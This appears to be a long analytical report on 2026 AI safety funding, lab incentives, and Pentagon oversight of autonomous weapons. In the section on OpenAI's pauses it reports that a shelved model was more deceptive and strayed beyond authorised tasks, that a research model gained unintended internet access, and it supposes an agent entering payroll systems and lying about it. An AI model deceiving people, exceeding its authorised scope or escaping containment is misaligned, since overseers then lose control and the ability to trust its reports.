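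A July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that public worry about AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. One exception since then is the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who in September committed €50 million over three to seven years.

A funder that profits from AI companies may hesitate to pay for research that embarrasses them. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that its policy grants stay independent. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, however, depends on OpenAI's success.

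### Governments and shared funds

*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, counting programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also studies threats such as hacking, so its whole budget isn't comparable with a foundation's safety grants.

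The institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI follow human intentions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among its backers. Manifund found no published breakdown of contributions, so outsiders can't tell how much each company gave.

In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, based on the value Nvidia announced. Donating computing costs a chip maker less than donating the same amount in cash, and researchers who build their tools on Nvidia's chips may buy more of them later. The researchers would still get computing that few universities can afford.

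Some American funding for AI safety work comes from the military. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university work on understanding and controlling AI. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year.

Start-ups have also raised about $268 million of venture capital for safety work, according to the same count that covers government programmes. These investors expect a return, so they favour safety tools that someone will buy, such as software that monitors a company's AI agents. Fewer customers pay for research on how a future system might deceive its makers.

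### Inside the labs

The labs jointly give little to AI safety work. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, set up a safety fund of "$10 million+". It distributed most of that in 2024 and 2025, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The fund's $10 million was 0.03 percent of that.

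The labs spend far more on their own staff and computers, but much of this work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and easier to control. Testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon produces evidence that salespeople can show to customers such as banks. Security engineers protect a model that is both dangerous and the company's most valuable asset. Safety researchers and product teams also share computers, so someone has to decide how much of the cost to assign to each.

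A published figure for a lab's safety spending would mean little without a list of what it includes. For example, a lab might spend $50 million on studying how its models work internally, $200 million on testing them for dangerous behaviour, $400 million on training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and $350 million on security. It could truthfully report safety spending of $50 million, $250 million, $650 million or $1 billion, depending on which of these it counted.

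Grant totals leave out almost all of the labs' own work. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but the field gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. One likely reason is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind do a lot of this research themselves. Some grants to organisations may also fund interpretability without naming it.

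### Why a company would pay

The most obvious reason for an AI lab to fund safety work is demand from business customers. A company that lets an AI agent handle its invoices needs to know that the agent won't delete them, invent new ones or email them to a stranger. Much of the research that would reduce such failures is safety research, so a lab can recover part of its spending through sales.

Customers' behaviour suggests that this incentive is real but limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45 percent over three months, which was slow by its standards. He attributes this mostly to how good the models were in practice. Users disliked several versions of Claude, there were problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. None of these reasons concerns the long-term risks of AI, although data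 retention matters to customers with confidential data.

Customers also dislike safeguards that get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a model in September and said it would intervene 85 percent less often in medical and biology questions, with about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity for some users. This could mean weaker protection, or better-targeted protection that no longer stops a nurse from asking about drug doses. A hospital would welcome the change in either case, so sales figures are a poor guide to whether a safeguard works.

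The clearest case of people choosing a supplier because of its military policy involves consumers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Some of the people who downloaded it probably admired the decision, and others may just have seen the company in the news. The app is free to download, so the chart doesn't show how many became paying customers. The partner that dropped Claude for its Food and Drug Administration work, by contrast, was responding to Trump's order, not necessarily to Anthropic's views on weapons.

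An accident can drive customers away much faster than good safety work attracts them. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that any safety incident or controversy, real or perceived, "could prove significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Lansing adds that talking loudly about the dangers is also good publicity.

Liability should work in a similar way, and government investigators can impose costs before any court does. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic lists the inquiry among its risks. A lab with good records of its safety tests will find such a demand easier to answer.

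Insurance could turn occasional large losses into a yearly bill. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer charged a careless lab $60 million a year and a careful one $20 million. The careless lab could then spend up to $40 million a year on becoming careful without losing money. This incentive is mostly theoretical. Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and nobody has one for the most serious accidents that frontier AI might cause. Labs don't usually publish their premiums, so outsiders can't tell whether insurance has changed any lab's budget.

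Regulation gives companies a stronger reason to pay for safety work than customer demand does, because they have to comply whether or not customers care. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, took effect in 2026. Lansing points out that Anthropic had opposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, although its objections softened after lawmakers amended the text. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic has been promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

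A careful company can gain from rules like these even if it finds them expensive, because its rivals face the same costs. Anthropic warns investors that the measures it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and doesn't present them as an advantage. Lansing suspects that Anthropic wants to keep regulation in its own hands. That could be true even if Anthropic sincerely wants rules, since a company can want them and still prefer the ones that suit it.

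Recruitment may matter as much as any of this, since most machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 wanted their field to prioritize safety more. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people inside the company have raised concerns about catastrophic risks. A lab that ignored such concerns could lose staff who would be very hard to replace. But surveys and warnings don't show how many people have chosen an employer because of its safety work, or how much salary they gave up.

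### Why it would pay too little

When a company prevents a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, and the company would have to pay $5 billion of the damage. The measure is worth $500 million to society, five times its cost, but only $50 million to the company, so a manager who looks only at profit will turn it down.

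Safety research is also easy to share. If one lab publishes a method for detecting deceptive models, its competitors can use it immediately without having paid for the research. This benefits everyone else, but it gives each lab a reason to hope that another will do the work.

Delaying a model release can cost an AI company more than the safety research itself. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion a month and was growing 45 percent a quarter, or about 13 percent a month. If growth stopped for one month, that month's sales would be roughly $740 million lower, which is more than the foundations in Manifund's table gave to AI safety in all of 2025. This calculation overstates the effect of a delay because it assumes that growth depends entirely on releasing new models, but it shows why managers worry about even a short one.

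Anthropic changed its own safety policy under this pressure. The original contained a promise that could have stopped the company from releasing a model. In February 2026, the company replaced this promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself on, according to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that a careful lab doesn't make the world safer by stopping while others continue at full speed.

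Kaplan has a point, because if the careful lab drops out, less careful ones will decide how the most powerful models behave. But every lab can say the same about the others. Anthropic later wrote, "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*. Verifying a pause would require inspectors or monitoring systems. The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race because he thinks they stalled the laws that would have bound them all.

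Buyers can't easily reward a careful lab, because they can't see most of what it does. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but finding out whether it would sabotage one task in 10,000 takes far more work, and the customer may never learn the answer. Two labs could therefore make the same safety claims even if one had spent ten times as much on safety as the other. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This would at least give buyers something to compare.

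But Anthropic says regulators have used its disclosures "as the basis for heightened scrutiny" and could treat it more strictly than less transparent competitors. If so, a lab that looks hard for problems and publishes what it finds may end up worse off than one that doesn't look for them.

### OpenAI stops its own work

In 2026 OpenAI accepted some of the costs of AI safety work by twice halting work on its models. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

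OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

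The pauses must have cost money, though outsiders can only guess how much. A lab that rents $10 billion of training computers a year (an invented figure) would waste about $300 million if they all sat idle for eleven days. But OpenAI could have used some of its machines for other work, such as serving customers. By shelving the release, OpenAI also gave up a product launch while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and trying to win business customers. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the gap probably lasted only weeks.

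Only part of the cost should count as a gift to the public. The second pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own containment, so some of its cost came from having spent too little earlier. The shelved model also sounds like a bad product. A business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to stray into the payroll system and then lie about it. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, and might have done so even if it cared only about its customers.

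The new rules are better evidence of a lasting commitment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The company has an interest in looking careful after a bad few months, but it is also telling customers and future investors that its products will arrive later. Its commitment will be tested when a rival releases something better while an OpenAI model is still waiting for review.

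### What Anthropic told investors

Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long lists of risks are usual in prospectuses, but Anthropic goes further than most in telling investors that its industry's products could threaten humanity. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also says its views on safety could make it a political target.

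Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance profit with a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must weigh its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

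A public benefit charter is meant to let directors consider more than the price when someone offers to buy the company, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they thought he was the wrong person to own it. A public benefit charter permits directors to put safety ahead of some profit, but the duty to balance three interests doesn't fix an amount for any of them. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

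New shareholders in Anthropic will have little power to demand cuts in safety spending, which depends heavily on what the company's seven founders want. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will protect safety in particular. He thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

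Anthropic can afford a large safety budget, but its profits are still thin. In the first half of 2026 it lost $693 million from operations on revenue of $16.3 billion. By its own adjusted measure, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion, or about 10 percent of revenue. Spending another $1 billion on safety work would have erased more than half of that profit, but it would have used less than one percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand. He puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times that amount, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for them.

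Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company, and so plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic could answer that a prospectus is a legal document for investors, and that its own discusses catastrophic risk openly. It could add that it has told buyers in advance that it will support rules that may reduce its growth, so a shareholder who later objects to such rules can't claim to have been misled.

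Anthropic's most expensive promise is to give at least 5 percent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. Its founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the company's value after its first day of trading, 5 percent would be worth about $87.5 billion. If the fund spent one percent of that each year on AI safety, it would give $875 million a year, more than all the foundations in Manifund's table gave in 2025. But the fund could equally spend its money on malaria nets or retraining for people who lose their jobs. Safety researchers paid by the fund would also have a reason to hope that Anthropic's share price stayed high.

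### Safety money beside weapons money

A fair comparison needs the same year and the same kind of money on both sides. In 2025, outside donors gave about $566 million to AI safety, according to Manifund's table, while outside investors put $9.6 billion into defence start-ups, by Crunchbase's narrow count. Investors put about $17 into those companies for each dollar that donors gave to safety.

The ratio is rough. Many of the start-ups make radars, boats or software that will never select a target, so the $9.6 billion overstates the money going to autonomous weapons. The safety figure leaves out government funding and the labs' own research. If the labs together spent $2 billion on safety, another invented figure, the ratio would fall below four to one. But the weapons figure should then include what the Pentagon and the prime contractors spend on autonomous weapons, which would raise the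 ratio again.

Even an exact ratio couldn't show that weapons take money away from safety. A venture fund that has promised to triple its investors' money can't give it to a charity that studies deceptive models. If every defence start-up closed, the fund would look for other companies that might grow as fast. Moskovitz and Tuna aren't choosing between safety grants and drones. Funding for both rose in 2026, but this doesn't prove the two are independent, because safety funding might have risen faster without the competition.

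The two fields are more likely to compete for people than for money. Coefficient is looking for founders to start new safety organisations, and it offers organisations that are ready to expand from $20 million to more than $200 million. This suggests that Coefficient, the largest funder, doesn't have enough people it trusts to spend its money. Funding is harder to get for smaller applicants. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, attracted 581 applications and funded 33.

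Researchers could use employment records to check whether defence companies are hiring people who would otherwise work on safety. They would need to trace where members of safety teams go when they leave, and where the AI engineers at companies such as Anduril and Helsing worked before. If most of those engineers came from robotics or self-driving cars, the growth of defence start-ups has probably drawn few people away from safety work. Salary data would also help, because if defence companies bid up the pay of people who can test AI systems, a safety charity with a fixed grant can hire fewer of them, even if none of its staff leave.

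The best evidence of how a military contract affects a lab's safety work would be the number of safety staff and their share of the lab's computing power before and after signing, compared with the same figures at a lab that didn't sign. OpenAI has promised security-cleared safety researchers for its Pentagon work. The contract would add to OpenAI's safety staff if it required the company to hire more researchers, but not if OpenAI moved them from its other safety research.

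## Whether military buyers pay for safe and tested weapons

Armed forces need weapons that work, so the market might reward safety even if no rule requires it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, seems to hold a similar view. In September 2026, he argued that the military must be able to use software for any legal purpose, without constraints, and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could handle any harms (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). Whether the market and such talks can handle those harms depends on who suffers when a weapon fails.

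### Which failures the buyer pays for

In an example with invented figures, an army wants to destroy 100 vehicles with drones costing $50,000 each. If 60 percent of the drones hit their targets, it needs about 167 of them, for $8.3 million. If 80 percent do, it needs 125, for $6.25 million. The army could pay up to about $66,700 for each of the more reliable drones and be no worse off, so the maker can charge up to a third more for them.

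If one flight in 500 hits a civilian vehicle, and better software would cut this to one in 5,000, the expected number of such hits over 167 flights would fall from 0.33 to 0.03. But the army would still need almost exactly as many drones, so by the same arithmetic it would pay almost nothing for the improvement. It may pay anyway, because its officers don't want to kill civilians, its lawyers insist or its government fears bad press. These motives vary much more between armies than the wish to hit a tank does.

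Accidents that kill an army's own soldiers or its allies fall somewhere in between. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June about the risks of rewriting the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy too quickly. He asked how the new rules would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might cause or exploit an accident to make other countries withdraw bases and overflight rights, according to Senator Gallego's office (2026). Friendly fire and the loss of those rights would both harm the Pentagon itself, which is presumably why Gallego used them to try to persuade Hegseth.

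A weapon can also work as designed and kill the wrong people. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran. It had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date, so a more accurate missile would have hit the same building. The military reportedly used Claude to help organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign, but NOTUS does not report that AI chose the school.

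Escalation is even less likely to cost the supplier money. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. A company whose drone set off a border clash would not pay for the fighting that followed, and might sell more drones because of it.

American suppliers also have some protection in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that doesn't know about a danger because it never tested for it can therefore use this defence without having warned anyone. Start-ups that sell finished weapons of their own design may find the defence harder to use,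 because the government may not have approved any specifications. Even then, a victim's family abroad would struggle to bring a case.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the current version of the Pentagon's policy, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability, but he also wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

### Two reviews before a weapon reaches soldiers

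That policy, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main way of making suppliers prove their weapons are safe enough. The 2023 version requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations. The Department of Defense sets out what they must verify:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
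|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same, but with the under secretary for acquisition instead of research |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow it |
| Control | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Operators can see its status and switch functions on and off |
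| Harm to others | The design accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate check, though the trials and legal review bear on it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before fielding a weapon, officials also need a system for detecting when its surroundings, its data or the way soldiers use it has changed enough to cause failures.

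The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and for a standard of testing that fits the possible consequences, but it sets no maximum error rate. This lets officials demand more from a weapon meant for towns than from one meant for the open sea. But a supplier can't tell from the text how many trials will be enough, which makes them hard to budget for.

Many products never face the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves. So are supervised defensive weapons, such as a ship's anti-missile gun, that fire only at objects. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling their electronics. All of these still need testing and a legal review, but their makers don't have to wait for two reviews by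 three senior Pentagon officials. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent.

The exemptions give companies a commercial reason to keep a person involved. A weapon whose operator chooses from a list of targets, such as the Bumblebee drone, can go to soldiers without either review, but it normally needs both if the company later adds a mode that chooses targets itself.

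An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved. Ukrainian units received software updates within days or weeks. A supplier trying to match that pace for the Pentagon has good reason to seek broad approval at the start or describe each update as minor.

Because the reviews are secret, passing one is of almost no use in advertising a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review that the Pentagon introduced in 2012. After the 2023 revision, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A foreign army comparing two American drones therefore can't learn from public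 sources whether either has passed.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews of it (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what a supplier has to show.

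The memorandum gives only general instructions for the rewrite. The new directive should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy that military AI must be reliable and controllable. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the update may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses but keep human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems.

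The 2023 version has no such requirement, but a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The confusion matters commercially because, if the new version did require a person to select every target, the American market for lethal autonomous weapons would mostly disappear, while suppliers of semi-autonomous drones would be little affected.

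Commentators disagree about whether Trump's memorandum favours speed or caution. Small Wars Journal stresses speed, because the memorandum drops several layers of review that the Biden administration had required before agencies could deploy AI. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) points to the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing and contrasts it with Trump's earlier hands-off approach. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum has no framework like the one that came with the Biden policy it replaces, which prohibited some uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

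Klare and EPIC disagree less than they seem to. Trump kept the requirement that AI should work for the people using it, but dropped detailed rules that mainly protected everyone else. A buyer concerned only with its own interests would do much the same. However, the memorandum still mentions minimising harm to civilians and makes commanders answerable for civil liberties.

The memorandum could also create some demand for the kind of safety research that AI labs do, because it requires agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work on. But it provides no money for this research. It also orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and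 plans for a test range that depend on Congress providing the funds.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The senior reviewers rely on test results, and the Pentagon has cut the office that checks those results. That office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen trials for more than four decades. Its staff judge whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, and they don't answer to the managers who want to buy it.

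On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate work that was redundant or that the law did not require, and to reduce its civilian staff. He expected the change to save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian posts before and after:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
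| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

According to GAO, the office had 89 civilian posts and lost 59, though Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100. The office later got 15 posts back, mostly for space and cyber. The land, air and naval teams, which would presumably evaluate most armed drones, boats and ground vehicles, went from 48 posts before the order to 19 in January.

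The office also shortened the list of weapons programmes it oversees, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were still nearly four programmes per civilian post, up from three. Had the list stayed at 265, there would have been almost six.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Missing records affect competition too, because a careful company can't charge more for a better weapon if nobody has documented the flaws in its rival's.

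The office's coverage is thinnest on the fast-track route for new weapons, where start-ups hope to sell. In February 2026 it was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to Defense News, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The armed services pay for most trials from their own programmes. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

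Hegseth had a point about the old system. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Its earlier report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which test repeatedly during development and still get products to market quickly. It then made 13 recommendations for updating those policies. This supports testing differently, but it is hard to see how having fewer people who understand the results would help.

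The office responsible for the Pentagon's AI principles is also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), which summarises another GAO audit. By April the Pentagon had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, or 55 percent, against a target of 76 percent for the previous fiscal year. The number of completed tasks is a poor measure of safety because many tasks produce policies. GAO criticised the Pentagon for having no measure of whether the plan was working. Officials also acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

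The Pentagon is trying to buy weapons faster. In November 2026 Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

### Do failures cost a company its orders?

If buyers punish unreliable weapons, companies should lose sales after a failure. There are few public cases, and armies don't publish most test results, so the available evidence is only suggestive.

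During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The United States kept buying Patriot even though the dead were its own and allied airmen. An army that fears ballistic missiles has few alternatives. The Senate's 2027 spending bill would provide multiyear contracts for Patriot interceptors, among other munitions.

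The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May, and that sailors had warned of a risk to life. That August, a trial of the company's Anvil interceptor, which rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In Ukraine, soldiers from the SBU security service found that Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and did not reveal fundamental flaws.

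Anduril's orders don't seem to have suffered. In March 2026, four months after the article, the Army gave the company its agreement worth up to $20 billion, and two months later investors doubled its valuation. The Army may have had good reasons, since it was buying a different product, software for shooting down drones, and presumably had its own test results. Anduril could also fairly argue that a company that never fails in trials is running easy trials, and that cancelling orders after every failure would encourage suppliers to hide failures.

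The Altius is harder to explain in this way, because it failed in combat. In March 2025, after the SBU soldiers had given up on it, Britain announced a deal of about £30 million to send more Altius drones to Ukraine, using an international fund. Anduril may have improved the drone in the meantime, and other Ukrainian units may have liked it. But Ukraine's front-line units, which are often the toughest judges of a drone, have less influence on sales when a foreign government is the buyer.

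One supplier lost work, at least for a while, after two accidents in Navy trials of drone boats, which Reuters reported in August 2025. In one, a boat from BlackSea Technologies ran into a stalled boat from Saronic and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

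The boat accidents fit the claim that buyers care about reliability, especially when failures could hurt nearby sailors. The Patriot and Anduril cases suggest that buyers will tolerate a lot of problems if they badly want the product or have few alternatives. No company in these cases lost an order because its weapon had harmed foreign civilians.

A proper test would compare the reliability of many weapons in trials with the orders that followed. Much of the data for this is available only inside the Pentagon.

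### Rules that could make safety a condition of sale

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If purchasing officers could consult those records, a clean history could help a company sell its weapons, though companies might then argue over what counts as an incident.

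The draft's technical requirements would cost suppliers more. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A ship's gun can do this easily, but a drone that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit its record first. The draft also calls for ways to intervene and for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. But jamming, a main reason for making drones autonomous, makes manual control impossible. Read strictly, the Senate's rule could therefore exclude the products that customers most want, unless a drone that aborts by itself when it loses contact counts as safe. Many drones would then turn back just short of the target, and their missions would fail.

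The testing office would have to ensure that weapons work against an enemy that adapts, with about half the civilian posts it had in May 2025. Slow testing is expensive for a start-up that has to raise money every year or so. If Congress wants the rules to favour careful companies over those that can simply afford to wait, it will also have to pay for testers.

The committee would also forbid the military to let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which would cost drone makers nothing. The House version of the bill would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leave most of the details to the department. A supplier would have less to comply with under the House text, but also less certainty, since a future secretary could change the rules without asking Congress. In the summer, Arms Control Today described final passage of the Senate's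 rules as uncertain.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin explains. A company like Helsing can therefore sell targeting software to an army without meeting the Act's requirements, while a firm that sells one vision system to both farmers and soldiers may have to meet them for its sales to farmers. The exemption slightly favours companies that sell only to armed forces. It also means that a European lab that refuses a military use has only its contract to rely on, not a regulator. European governments could still write the Act's standards into their own weapons contracts, but suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the cost.

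Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. The convention's member states told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by its review conference in November 2026. The group's draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restrict the others, for instance by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block one. A year before the conference, the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, which more than 150 countries supported. A new protocol under the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states accept it, and binds only the states that accept it, so the conference could not have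 changed any supplier's legal duties by December.

A treaty would mostly affect exports. If enough foreign customers joined, an American company would need a version of its weapon that met the treaty's limits. Limits on time and area would cost fairly little to meet, since the Pentagon's directive already requires weapons to stay within the time and area that commanders set. A ban on attacking people would cost much more, because the company would lose that part of the market however well it tested its weapons. Investors may also doubt that a ban would last, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the treaty against anti-personnel mines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

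## The arguments for and against building these weapons

Better testing can make an autonomous weapon more reliable, but it can't settle whether a company should build one. Supporters and opponents disagree about what rival countries would do if the weapons weren't built, whether refusing to build them achieves anything, and whether they would spare lives. They also disagree about who should set the limits and how military funding affects AI research.

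### If rivals will build them anyway

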